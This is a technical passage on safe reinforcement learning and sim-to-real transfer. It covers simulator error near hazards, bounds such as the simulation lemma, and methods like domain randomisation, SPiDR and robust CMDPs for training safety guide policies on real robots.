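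The cause was the training data, which consisted of 10,000 recorded rows of walking with no falls, so the networks could not learn what falling looks like. Even when the auditors supplied the true history leading up to a real fall, these simulators predicted the fall within 0.2 seconds in at most 12 per cent of cases. Training had also led the failed policies to states and commands 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those of a reference policy. Anyone who builds a guide's simulator from recordings will have the same problem, because a careful operator has few recordings of its robots crashing.

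### Errors at the edge of danger

The simulator's errors matter most when the student is too close to an obstacle or approaching it too fast, because that is when the guide has to take over. In the middle of an empty floor, almost any guide is good enough, and the student can stay in control.

Stopping distance is a simple example of how a simulator's errors can affect safety. A car with speed $v$ on a floor with friction coefficient $\mu$ needs at least $v^2/(2\mu g)$ to stop, where $g$ is 9.81 metres per second squared. At 4 metres a second, this is 1.02 metres if $\mu$ is 0.8 and 1.63 metres if $\mu$ is 0.5. Suppose the simulator uses 0.8, the real value is 0.5, and the guide takes control when the car is 1.3 metres from a tyre. In the simulator, the car stops with nearly 30 centimetres to spare. In reality, it hits the tyre at 1.8 metres a second. If the guide had taken control at 3 metres,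 the car could have stopped in time despite the error in the friction.

A safety critic trained in this simulator would misplace the edge as well. It would have learned how a car brakes on the simulated floor, so it would estimate a future cost close to zero at 1.3 metres. If this estimate triggers the takeover, the guide takes over too late and then brakes less effectively than it did in training. In *SLowRL*, Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) call it "perilous" to rely on a critic trained in simulation, since the sim-to-real gap affects the safety signal too. They were commenting on earlier methods, though, and did not measure how large such critics' errors are.

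Simulators may also be at their least accurate near the edge. Chandra Shekar and colleagues note that tyre models lose accuracy when the tyres are at the limit of their grip, which is where a car in trouble is likely to be. The usual measures of simulator quality can easily miss this. Aljalbout and colleagues define the gap in the dynamics as an average over the states and actions that occur on the real system:

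$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Bigl[D\bigl(\mathcal{P}_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\big\|\,\mathcal{P}_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where $D$ measures how much the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones. If the real data contain 99 moments of ordinary driving for every near miss, then an error that occurs only in near misses counts for one hundredth of its size. A more practical measure, the offline replay error, comes from feeding a recorded series of real commands into the simulator and comparing the simulated path with the real one. It has the same weakness, since most recordings are of uneventful driving.

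Collecting better data means running the real machine closer to its limits. Chandra Shekar and colleagues ran their real J-turns only at about 6 metres a second, where the simulator predicted that the car would stay clear of its limits. This was sensible, but it doesn't show how well the simulator predicts a rollover. *Physical AI* recommends controlled pushes, low-speed trials and harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, which can reduce the uncertainty without reaching the conditions that cause real accidents.

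### Violations in simulation and on a real arm

Most comparisons of simulated and real robots look at task completion. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also compares how often the robot breaks safety rules. It contains 200 simulated household tasks for a robot arm, with rules such as closing a jar before lifting it and not toppling the tableware. A program checks the rules at every step, whether or not the arm completes the task. The policies are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

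Three policies trained on safe demonstrations attempted two of the demonstrated tasks, both in the simulator and on a real Franka arm. The tasks were to retrieve an object from clutter and to open a drawer without knocking anything over. Each policy attempted both tasks in a familiar scene and in altered ones, where the target had a new colour or the objects had moved. Each of the twelve combinations of policy, task and scene type had 30 simulated runs and 30 real ones. The table gives the number of runs in which a policy broke a rule, summed over the three policies.

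| Task and scene | Simulated runs with a violation | Real runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter, familiar | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Clutter, altered | 0 of 90 | 53 of 90 |
| Drawer, familiar | 27 of 90 | 29 of 90 |
| Drawer, altered | 19 of 90 | 37 of 90 |
| All runs | 46 of 360 | 123 of 360 |

The simulator was good at showing which policy was better. Across the twelve combinations, simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 for task success and 0.88 for safe completion, but only 0.09 for violations. Safe completion seems to be predictable mainly because completion is. An arm that fails harmlessly and one that fails by sweeping the tableware onto the floor both score zero for safe completion.

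The clutter task is the most worrying case. Seven policies attempted it about 5,800 times in the main simulated experiments without a violation, but more than half of the real runs in altered scenes had one. The simulator may have been almost incapable of producing this kind of accident, in which case more simulated runs would not have revealed the problem.

Twelve points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship between simulated and real violation rates. The real scenes were only approximate copies of the simulated ones. Human operators scored the real runs and a program scored the simulated ones, so some of the difference may come from the scoring. But the operators recorded only 4 violations in the familiar clutter scene, so unusually strict scoring is unlikely to explain the 53 in the altered scenes.

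More encouragingly, *Sim2Val* (2025) reports a high correlation between road tests of a self-driving car and simulations of the same events, on measures that include the distance to the nearest other road user. Each simulation began by replaying two seconds of a recorded drive and then ran for only eight more, which probably helped by leaving it little time to drift from reality. Measuring distance probably helped too, because a small error in the simulation changes the distance only slightly, even when it turns a near miss into a collision.

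Even a perfect correlation between simulation and reality would not guarantee that a policy stays within its cost budget. If every policy slipped three times as often in reality as in the simulator, the correlation would be 1, but the robot with a simulated cost of 0.2 would have a real cost of 0.6, which exceeds its budget of 0.5.

### Safety through inaction

A robot arm can get a good safety score by doing nothing. Peng and colleagues tested three policies as their developers had released them, without further training on ManiGuard's tasks. The policies broke no rule in 78 to 83 per cent of simulated runs but completed the task in less than 2 per cent. In half to four-fifths of the runs without a violation, the arm never touched an object relevant to the task. When the arm did touch one, it went on to break a rule 30 to 54 per cent of the time.

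The overall violation rate is the product of two quantities:

$$\Pr(\text{violation})=\Pr(\text{engaged})\times\Pr(\text{violation}\mid\text{engaged}),$$

where "engaged" means that the arm touched a relevant object. For one policy, $\pi_0$, training on safe demonstrations reduced the violation rate among engaged runs from 30 to 25 per cent. But it also increased engagement from 56 to 96 per cent, so the overall violation rate rose from 17 to 24 per cent. The policy had become more careful, and it broke more rules because it had started to do things. The ANYmal audit contains a simpler case, a policy that never fell because it stood still.

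A guide can sometimes protect its student by stopping, as when a car brakes and waits next to a tyre, although this would not work in a helicopter. But a guide can also have a low violation rate because it keeps away from hazards. A low rate is therefore weak evidence of how the guide will act when it takes over at speed, half a metre from a tyre.

The J-turn tests show how much the starting situation can matter. The controller succeeded 90 per cent of the time in the conditions it was developed in. When Chandra Shekar and colleagues varied the weather, the starting state and the controller's own switching points, it passed only 16.9 per cent of 1,152 simulated trials. It failed every trial that began half a second after the car appeared on the road, probably because the car was still settling on its suspension. A useful safety test for a guide would therefore start it in states that a student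 is likely to leave it in, and report those results separately from its results when it drives alone.

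## When a guide that is safe in the simulator is safe outside it

Simulated tests predict how a guide will behave on the real machine only if engineers know something about how the simulator differs from the machine. Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe on the real machine when the simulator reproduces the guide's future costs exactly. An older result, the simulation lemma, limits how far the real cost can exceed the simulated cost when the simulator is slightly wrong.

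### Three assumptions

The real state usually contains things that the simulator leaves out, such as the goal in SaGui's experiments. Yang and colleagues use a function $\Xi$ (a capital xi) to turn each real state into a simulator state. In the real state $s$, the guide does what it learned to do in $\Xi(s)$. Their result needs three assumptions:

- The robot has the same actions in the simulator and in reality.
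- The simulator's cost budget is no larger than the real one: $d_{\text{sim}}\le d_{\text{real}}$.
- $\Xi$ merges two real states into one simulator state only if they have the same future cost. That is, if $\Xi(s)=\Xi(s')$, then $Q^c_{\text{real}}(s,a)=Q^c_{\text{real}}(s',a)$ for every action $a$. Here $Q^c$ is the true future cost, not a safety critic's estimate of it.

Treating different states as the same is called *state abstraction*, and the third assumption makes the abstraction cost-preserving. A lemma follows from it and the shared actions. For every real state and action, the guide has the same future cost in both systems:

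$$Q^c_{\text{sim}}(\Xi(s),a)=Q^c_{\text{real}}(s,a).$$

The theorem combines the inequality with the safety budgets. If the left-hand side is at most the simulator budget $d_{\text{sim}}$, then the right-hand side is too. Since $d_{\text{sim}}$ is at most the real budget $d_{\text{real}}$, a guide that is safe in the simulator is also safe on the real task.

This last step applies the budget to every state and action, which is stricter than the usual definition of a safe policy. A guide that meets its budget on average over starting positions may exceed the budget from some of them, and by the lemma it will do so by the same amount in reality. The average carries over only if real episodes have the same mix of starting positions as simulated ones.

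### A hazard and a goal

Suppose a robot's state includes its own position and speed, the position of a hazard two metres ahead, and the position of its goal. Two states differ only in whether the goal is to the left or to the right. $\Xi$ deletes the goal, so both become the same simulator state. Merging them is harmless because the guide acts identically in both and is equally likely to hit the hazard.

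If the simulator's state leaves out the robot's speed, a guide that is safe in the simulator can be unsafe outside it. A robot parked two metres from a hazard would share a simulator state with one racing towards the hazard from the same distance. If their future costs are 0 and 1, and the simulator gives them equal weight, it will assign both a cost of 0.5, which is too low for the robot that is about to crash.

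Yang and colleagues state the third assumption for every policy on the real task, and even the harmless merger violates it in that form. A student that drives straight to its goal will cross the hazard if the goal lies behind the hazard but not if the goal is off to one side, so two states that differ only in the goal have different future costs. The theorem still holds because its proof uses the assumption only for policies that act through $\Xi$, as the guide does. But it guarantees nothing about the student, which has to respond to the goal.

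### Leaving the simulator one step later

The proof adapts a method that *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) used for rewards. It involves a hypothetical robot that spends its first $T$ steps in the simulator and the rest of the episode in the real world. If the robot's expected cost is the same for every $T$, then it is the same in the simulator as in the real world.

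With $T=0$, the whole episode is real and there is nothing to prove. With $T=1$, the robot starts in a simulator state that represents several real states. The expected cost from there is a weighted average of the real future costs of those states. By the third assumption, these costs are all equal, so the average equals each of them.

For a larger $T$, suppose the claim holds for $T-1$. After one simulated step, the robot has $T-1$ steps left, so its expected cost over those steps equals the real expected cost. The first step used the simulator's costs and transition probabilities, which are weighted averages of the real ones. The total is again an average of equal real costs, so the claim holds for $T$.

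The effect of switching at step $T$ on the cost return shrinks to zero as $T$ grows, and the limit is a robot that never leaves the simulator. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, everything after step 1,000 adds at most $0.99^{1000}\times 100$, or about 0.004, to the cost return.

### A simulator made from the real world

The proof works because the simulator's probabilities are averages of the real ones. The paper's appendix defines them that way. For simulator states $z$ and $z'$,

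$$\mathcal{P}_{\text{sim}}(z'\mid z,a)=\sum_{s:\,\Xi(s)=z} w(s)\sum_{s':\,\Xi(s')=z'}\mathcal{P}_{\text{real}}(s'\mid s,a),$$

where the weights $w(s)$ of the real states merged into $z$ add up to 1. The costs are averages of the same kind. If the real robot slips with probability 0.003 in each of the merged states, the simulated one slips with probability 0.003.

In practice, engineers build simulators from equations and measurements, without knowing $\mathcal{P}_{\text{real}}$. The theorem allows a simulator to leave out details that do not affect safety, such as the goal, but it does not cover a simulator with a wrong friction coefficient or a missing motor delay. The SaGui experiments do not test such errors either, since the guide's training task and the student's task differ only in the goal.

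Yang and colleagues acknowledge that if the distribution of trajectories changes, the training task "may not provide useful safety information", and they say engineers should then consider other methods.

Abel and colleagues relax one part of the result by letting the map merge states that are only similar. If the best achievable values of merged states differ by at most $\varepsilon$, the values computed after merging are wrong by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The same derivation applies to a guide's cost return. With $\gamma=0.99$, merging states whose future costs differ by 0.05 can produce an error of 5, which was the entire cost budget on SaGui's easiest map. The bound covers only errors from merging and assumes that the simulator's physics is correct.

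### The simulation lemma

Wagenmaker and colleagues used the simulation lemma to bound the reward that a policy can lose in transfer, and the same lemma bounds the extra cost it can incur. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, prove a version of the cost bound for a fixed policy and a simulator with the right costs but the wrong physics.

It measures errors by *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a robot slips with probability 0.001 in the simulator and 0.003 in reality, and nothing else differs, the total variation is 0.002. Let $\varepsilon_0$ be the total variation between the simulated and real starting states. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be the total variation between the simulated and real transitions, averaged over the states and actions that the guide visits in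 the simulator, with earlier steps counting more. If no step can cost more than $c_{\max}$, then

$$J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ J_C^{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{c_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\left(\varepsilon_0+\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon_T}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

This formula also follows from imagining a robot that changes worlds. An episode in which it leaves the simulator after $t$ steps differs in only one transition from an episode in which it leaves after $t+1$. With probability equal to the total variation at that point, that transition takes the robot to a different state. At worst, a robot that would have had no further costs then incurs $c_{\max}$ at every remaining step, for a discounted total of $c_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Discounting this total by $\gamma^{t+1}$ and summing over all $t$ gives the term with $\varepsilon_T$. A wrong starting state can add the same total from the first step, which gives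 the term with $\varepsilon_0$.

The table shows the resulting allowance, the most by which the real cost return can exceed the simulated one, for $c_{\max}=1$ and $\varepsilon_0=0$.

| $\gamma$ | $\varepsilon_T$ | Highest possible cost return | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 100 | 9.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 | 99 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.9 |

Suppose the real budget is 25. With an allowance of 9.9, engineers could train the guide to a simulated budget of 15.1 and be sure it will meet the real budget. With an allowance of 99, even a guide with zero simulated cost could exceed the real budget.

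The allowance grows so fast because $1-\gamma$ appears twice. The *effective horizon*, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is roughly the number of steps that matter after discounting. With a longer horizon, the simulator has more chances to be wrong and each error does more harm. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2022) describes this growth as quadratic and gives it as the reason some methods run a learned model for fewer than ten steps at a time.

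The allowance at $\gamma=0.9$ is small mainly because this discount factor gives almost no weight to a collision even one second away. Lowering the discount factor improves the bound without making the car any safer.

The starting states matter more for a guide than for a policy that always drives alone, because a guide starts wherever the student has left the robot. If one takeover in ten happens in a state the simulator never starts from, $\varepsilon_0$ is at least 0.1, which adds at least 10 to the allowance when $\gamma=0.99$. If the takeover states and the simulator's starting states don't overlap, $\varepsilon_0$ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even if the simulator's physics are perfect.

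### Why the bound is usually loose

The lemma assumes that every wrong transition leads to the worst possible future. Suppose the robot's chance of slipping at each step is 0.002 higher in reality than in the simulator, and each slip has a cost of 1, after which the robot walks on as before. With $\gamma=0.99$, the real cost return is about 0.2 higher than the simulated one. The lemma allows for a difference of 19.8, about 100 times as much, because it treats each slip as if the robot fell at every later step.

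Part of the excess is double counting. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the simulator get a new share of the probability wrong at every step, until more than all of it is wrong. With an error of 1 per cent per step, the shares add up to 200 per cent after 200 steps. The chance of at least one error by then is only 87 per cent. They track instead how much of the two distributions still overlaps. If the total variation is at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, and the costs and starting state are right, this gives

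$$\left|J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi)-J_C^{\text{sim}}(\pi)\right|\ \le\ c_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}\right).$$

The three allowances in the table fall to about 9.0, 49.7 and 0.83. No smaller limit is possible under the same conditions. Suppose a simulated robot stays safe forever, while the real one has a 1 per cent chance at each step of falling into a pit it can never leave, where it incurs a cost of 1 per step. The real robot's cost return is 49.7, exactly the limit the formula gives.

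This improvement requires a small error at every state. If only the average error $\varepsilon_T$ is small, the error can still be large in one place, and then the original figure of 99 can be correct. Suppose the simulator is wrong only about the first step of each episode. It predicts that the robot will reach safe ground, but the real robot always falls into the pit. With $\gamma=0.99$, the first step has a weight of 0.01 in the average, so $\varepsilon_T$ is 0.01. The simulated cost return is 0 and the real one is 99. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, also warn that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition.

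Lobel and Parr also give a bound for undiscounted episodes of fixed length. With an error of 0.001 at every state, the real cost over 1,000 steps can exceed the simulated cost by up to about 368. SaGui's hardest map has 1,000-step episodes and a cost budget of 25, so this kind of bound would be useful there only if the simulator were far more accurate.

Another reason for the looseness is that total variation ignores how far apart two predictions are. Suppose the simulator predicts that a braking car will stop after exactly 1.02 metres, and the real car always stops after 1.03. The two distances never match, so the total variation is 1, as it would be if the real car never stopped. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) recommends the *Wasserstein distance* instead. It measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution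 into the other, which in this example is one centimetre.

When the simulator's error is measured as a distance, its effect also depends on whether the system magnifies or damps small errors. Suppose the simulator's prediction is off by at most 1 millimetre per step, and let $K$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the gap between two nearby states. For a fixed series of commands, Asadi and colleagues prove that the error after $n$ steps is at most $1+K+K^2+\dots+K^{n-1}$ millimetres. After 100 steps, this bound is 2 centimetres if $K$ is 0.95, 10 centimetres if $K$ is 1, and 2.6 metres if $K$ is 1.05. A simulator may therefore be good enough for a stable cart but useless for a robot that is starting to topple, even if its errors per step are the same.

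Converting a distance into a cost also requires assuming that the future cost changes gradually from one state to the next. *SPiDR* makes this assumption to derive a Wasserstein version of the lemma, which it uses to train cautious policies. The assumption may fail next to a tyre, where a centimetre can separate a near miss from a collision.

Total variation also counts errors that have nothing to do with safety. Dann and colleagues give the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator without the television fails to predict what the robot's camera will see, so its measured error is huge, yet every policy has the same value in it as in reality. They argue that a simulator is good if every policy's value in it is close to its real value, which is a weaker requirement than predicting everything. Engineers could first use a cost-preserving map $\Xi$ to remove the television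 from the state and then measure $\varepsilon_T$ on what remains.

Finally, the bound does not depend on the direction of the simulator's error. Training on a simulated floor that is too slippery may make a guide more careful than it needs to be, but this error increases $\varepsilon_T$ just as too much grip does. Tangri and Calliess note that a gap between the simulator and reality uses up a policy's safety margin only when the simulator is too optimistic.

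### Finding out how wrong the simulator is

To use the lemma, engineers need a value for $\varepsilon_T$. Because $\varepsilon_T$ depends on $\mathcal{P}_{\text{real}}$, they can estimate it only from real data, as *SPiDR* acknowledges.

The amount of data needed can be large even for a single state. Suppose the simulator predicts that the robot will never slip at a certain spot. To be 95 per cent confident that the real probability is below 0.001, engineers would have to put the robot there about 3,000 times without seeing it slip, and then deal with all the other states. The original lemma is even harder to apply because it uses the largest error over all states and actions, which Luo and colleagues consider difficult to assess in practice.

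An average over the guide's own states sounds more manageable, but collecting the data directly means running the guide on the real machine before anyone knows that it is safe there. Recordings made by a different, trusted policy avoid that risk. Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma for such recordings, with an extra term for the difference between the two policies. For $\gamma=0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the extra term is

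$$\frac{2\sqrt2}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}\approx 28{,}000\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi},$$

where $\varepsilon_\pi$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of difference, between the policies' action probabilities in any state. The term reaches 100, the highest possible cost return, when $\varepsilon_\pi$ is only 0.0000125. If the trusted policy turns left half the time and the guide does so 50.25 per cent of the time, that is already enough. This bound is very loose too, but it shows how little a recording of one policy can guarantee about another.

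An estimate of $\varepsilon_T$ can also go out of date, because it applies to a particular guide and further training in the simulator changes which states that guide visits. Since training tends to steer the guide towards the simulator's mistakes, the new $\varepsilon_T$ may well be larger. Dann and colleagues propose finding these mistakes by training a policy whose reward is the simulator's error, then collecting real data in the states it visits. In their experiments, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that matter most by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. This is a good way to improve a simulator, but on a real car it could mean driving into the situations that the simulator predicts worst.

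Other guarantees depend less on the simulator. Wendl and colleagues prove safety throughout learning for a method that explores with a learned model of the dynamics and falls back on a cautious policy when necessary. Tangri and Calliess give a safety test whose guarantee holds however inaccurate the simulator is. They use the simulation lemma only to study how much real data the test will need.

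## Training the guide to allow for simulator error

Engineers usually cannot measure how wrong their simulator is, but they can train a policy to be careful where the simulator is likely to be wrong. Researchers designed most methods for this to train a single policy that runs on the real machine by itself, so the methods need some changes to produce a good guide.

### Training in many simulators at once

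Engineers may not know the friction of a floor, but they can usually give a plausible range. In domain randomisation, they draw many settings $\xi$ of the uncertain parameters from a distribution $\mu$, create a simulator for each setting, and train one policy in all of them. A single graphics card can run thousands of these simulators in parallel. With a cost budget, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\bigl[J_R^{\xi}(\pi)\bigr]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\bigl[J_C^{\xi}(\pi)\bigr]\le d,$$

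where $J_R^{\xi}$ and $J_C^{\xi}$ are the return and cost return in the simulator with setting $\xi$.

The cost return is already an average over episodes, and this constraint averages it again over simulators. Suppose a car has a cost return of 10 on nine simulated floors and 150 on a tenth that is icy. The average is 24, so the policy meets a budget of 25 and the safety weight stops rising. If the real floor is icy, the car's cost return will be six times the budget.

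A wider range of settings doesn't reliably help, because it can add easy simulators as well as hard ones. The developers of the SPiDR method, As and colleagues, trained policies for a simulated race car and widened the range of a throttle parameter, which controls how fast the car can go, from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The policies still exceeded the budget in a more realistic test simulator.

### SPiDR's bound on the real cost

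SPiDR, short for "Sim-to-real via Pessimistic Domain Randomization", keeps the many simulators but charges the policy extra for actions whose results are uncertain. It relies on a version of the simulation lemma that measures errors by Wasserstein distance. Let $W_\xi(s,a)$ be the distance between the next state in simulator $\xi$ and the real next state. Let $L_C$ be the most that the real future cost can change per unit of distance between two states. Then

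$$J_C^{\text{real}}(\pi)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mu}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\xi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(c_t+\gamma L_C\,W_\xi(s_t,a_t)\bigr)\right].$$

At each step, the simulator puts the robot a distance $W_\xi$ from where it would really be, which changes its future cost by at most $L_C W_\xi$. The discounted sum of these changes gives the bound.

For example, suppose moving the car by a centimetre changes its future cost by at most 0.1, so $L_C$ is 10 per metre. If the simulator misplaces the car by a millimetre at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the real cost return exceeds the simulated one by at most about 1.

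A simple remedy is to add the bound's extra term to the cost during training. If the policy keeps this enlarged cost return within $d$, its real cost return is within $d$ too. As and colleagues prove this for a term based on the largest error of any simulator in the range. Their term also includes a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ that makes it more cautious than the bound requires.

The theorem assumes that these errors are finite, that future cost varies gradually from state to state, and that some policy can meet the stricter constraint. If no policy can, the engineers need a better simulator or a safe way to learn on the real machine.

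### From unknown error to disagreement

Both $L_C$ and $W_\xi$ depend on the real system, so SPiDR replaces the unknown error with the disagreement among simulators. From the same state and action, $n$ simulators with different settings each predict the next state. The disagreement $v(s,a)$ is the variance of these predictions, summed over the components of the state, such as position and speed. The penalised cost is

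$$\tilde c(s,a)=c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a),$$

where $\lambda$ now sets the strength of the pessimism and is separate from the Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose a car brakes, and three simulators predict that it will stop after 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 metres. The mean is 1.2, so the sample variance is

$$\frac{(-0.2)^2+0^2+0.2^2}{3-1}=0.04.$$

With $\lambda=5$, the penalty is 0.2. (The proof in *SPiDR* divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$, which would give about 0.13, but a larger $\lambda$ makes up the difference.) If the predictions were half as far apart, at 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 metres, the penalty would fall by three quarters, to 0.05. If all three were 1.2 metres, the penalty would be zero, even if the real car stopped at a different distance.

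The algorithm changes only the way the program records costs:

1. The program draws a batch of simulators, and the policy drives in each of them.
2. At every step, the program also runs the current state and action through $n$ other simulators and collects their predictions of the next state.
3. It calculates $v$ from these predictions and adds $\lambda v$ to the cost of the step.
4. It discards the predictions, and the drive continues in the original simulator.
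5. An ordinary CMDP algorithm updates the policy, using the penalised costs.

With $n=1$ the variance is zero, and SPiDR reduces to domain randomisation. As and colleagues tried ensembles of 1 to 128 simulators on three simulated walking and running tasks. With eight or more simulators, the policies stayed within the budget on all three tasks. Larger ensembles had little effect on the return, and using up to 32 simulators increased the training time only slightly.

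In tests with a simulated pole on a cart, the predictions generally disagreed more as the force of the action grew. For any nonzero action, they disagreed most when the pole was nearly upright. A small difference there determines which way the pole falls, so it makes sense to be careful in that position.

### A race car and a quadruped

As and colleagues tested the method on two real robots, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1. The car had to reach a goal past three obstacles. Collisions at higher speeds incurred a higher cost, and each step outside the driving area incurred a cost of 1. The Go1 followed commands to walk and turn, and incurred a cost of 1 whenever any joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs can strike each other. They ran each policy five times on the car or ten times on the Go1, with five training runs per method.

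Policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation met the cost budget in simulation but greatly exceeded it on both robots, while SPiDR's policies stayed within it on both. On the car, SPiDR's policies also earned more reward, because the other policies drove faster and often overshot the goal. On the quadruped, the two methods lost about the same amount of reward in the transfer. SPiDR also kept the quadruped within its budget when PPO replaced SAC as the learning algorithm.

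The quadruped trials included a third method, RAMU, from Queeney and Benosman (2023), *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. RAMU followed the commands in only 12 ± 4.8 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in a single simulator, without domain randomisation. As and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason it failed, and point out that the two approaches could be combined.

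A simpler alternative to SPiDR is to train with a smaller budget. As and colleagues tried simulated budgets of 7.5 and 0 for the race car. Both reduced the real cost, but neither brought it within the real budget. With a budget of 0, the training algorithm failed to find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A smaller budget also requires the same extra caution everywhere, whereas a penalty on disagreement can let the policy drive normally where the predictions agree.

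Choosing $\lambda$ requires some data from the real machine. Engineers first measure the typical size of $v$ in simulation and pick values of $\lambda$ that make the penalty about as large as the cost. They then run the most cautious policy, trained with the largest $\lambda$, on the real machine and try smaller values until the real cost is close to the budget. The first trial is safe only if the initial $\lambda$ is large enough, which depends on the engineers' judgement of the simulator. The race car experiment tested $\lambda = 0$ and four values from 45 to 65, and 45 was enough to keep the cost within the budget while the car still reached its goal.

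### Simulators that are wrong together

Disagreement among the simulators shows how much a prediction depends on the settings the engineers chose to vary, but it cannot reveal an effect they left out of every simulator. If none of the simulators includes a braking delay, they may all predict the same stopping point, 40 centimetres too early.

As and colleagues give an example in which domain randomisation fails because the simulators share even a small error. An agent makes one choice and then stays forever in one of two rooms. The first room gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and the second gives neither. Suppose a bold action leads to the first room with probability 0.6 in every simulator and a cautious action does so with probability 0.5, but the real probabilities are 0.7 and 0.6. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a budget of 59.4, the bold action exactly meets the budget in simulation,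 so training selects it. Its real cost return is 69.3. Weighting the simulators differently cannot help because they are identical.

SPiDR's variance doesn't reveal the error either. For the bold action it is about 0.24, all of which comes from the random outcome. With the correct probability of 0.7, it would be slightly lower, at 0.21.

As and colleagues respond by assuming that the predictions always have some minimum spread. They consider this assumption mild because many real systems have noise in their motion and sensors. But that noise may be unrelated to the missing effect. Suppose every simulator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre to the stopping point. The variance rises from zero to 0.0001 square metres, but the shared error is still 40 centimetres. A very large $\lambda$ could make the penalty large enough, but the same penalty would apply wherever the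 noise is 1 centimetre, including in the middle of an empty floor. This is much like using a smaller budget, which failed on the real car.

The mathematics leads to the same conclusion. With a chosen level of confidence, the largest simulator error at any state and action satisfies

$$\max_{\xi}W_\xi\ \le\ b_1 v+b_2\varepsilon+\frac{b_3}{\sqrt{n}}+\frac{b_4}{n}.$$

The factors $b_1$ to $b_4$ are positive, and $\varepsilon$ bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real system, and of each simulator, from the average simulator. Anything that all the simulators omit therefore counts toward $\varepsilon$, which SPiDR doesn't measure. In the braking example, if the noise is Gaussian, $\varepsilon$ is at least 800, and the second term alone is more than 1,000 times the largest possible distance between two states.

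The corrections for a small ensemble are also too large to be useful. With eight simulators, ten possible states and 95 per cent confidence, the third term is more than four times that largest distance. Eight simulators were enough in the experiments, but this inequality cannot explain why. Tangri and Calliess add that SPiDR's guarantee applies to the training procedure, not to an individual policy in its real environment.

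The experiments are more encouraging. Every training simulator for the race car left out the forces between the tyres and the ground, but SPiDR still met the budget in a test simulator that included them. No other method in the comparison did. This is probably because the simulators disagree more at high speed, which is also when tyre forces matter most, so a policy that slows down reduces both the disagreement and the effect of the missing forces. Disagreement between simulators would not help the car avoid a cable on the floor if none of the simulators included one.

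### Planning for the worst simulator

A *robust* CMDP removes the average over simulators. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$ as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data, for example all those within a certain distance of an estimate. A robust policy must meet the budget under every one of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\mathcal{P}\in\mathcal{U}}J_R^{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{\mathcal{P}\in\mathcal{U}}J_C^{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)\le d.$$

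On the same ten floors, the relevant cost is 150 instead of 24, so training has to continue until the car is safe on ice.

This protects the real machine if its dynamics are in the set, but the problem is harder to solve. The dynamics that are worst for reward may differ from those that are worst for cost. For example, a floor with a lot of drag might slow the car most, while a slippery one causes the most collisions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an algorithm that does not need strong duality, which many Lagrangian methods rely on, but it assumes that a program can already calculate a policy's worst-case value.

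A common simplification, which *Fuz-RL* (2026) uses, is to define the set separately for each state and action. The worst case can then combine the least favourable results of all the actions, even if no single floor could produce them all. This can make the policy more cautious than any real floor requires.

RAMU is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It takes a distribution over possible dynamics and gives more weight to those with higher costs or lower rewards under the current policy. Queeney and Benosman prove that this is equivalent to planning for the worst *distribution* over dynamics within a certain set. In the floor example, averaging over only the worst five floors would give a cost of 38, which is over the budget but far below 150.

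*Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) compares RAMU with a method that plans for worst-case dynamics. The worst-case method was safe in 87 per cent of test environments and RAMU in 80 per cent, but RAMU earned slightly more reward.

### Becoming less cautious as data arrives

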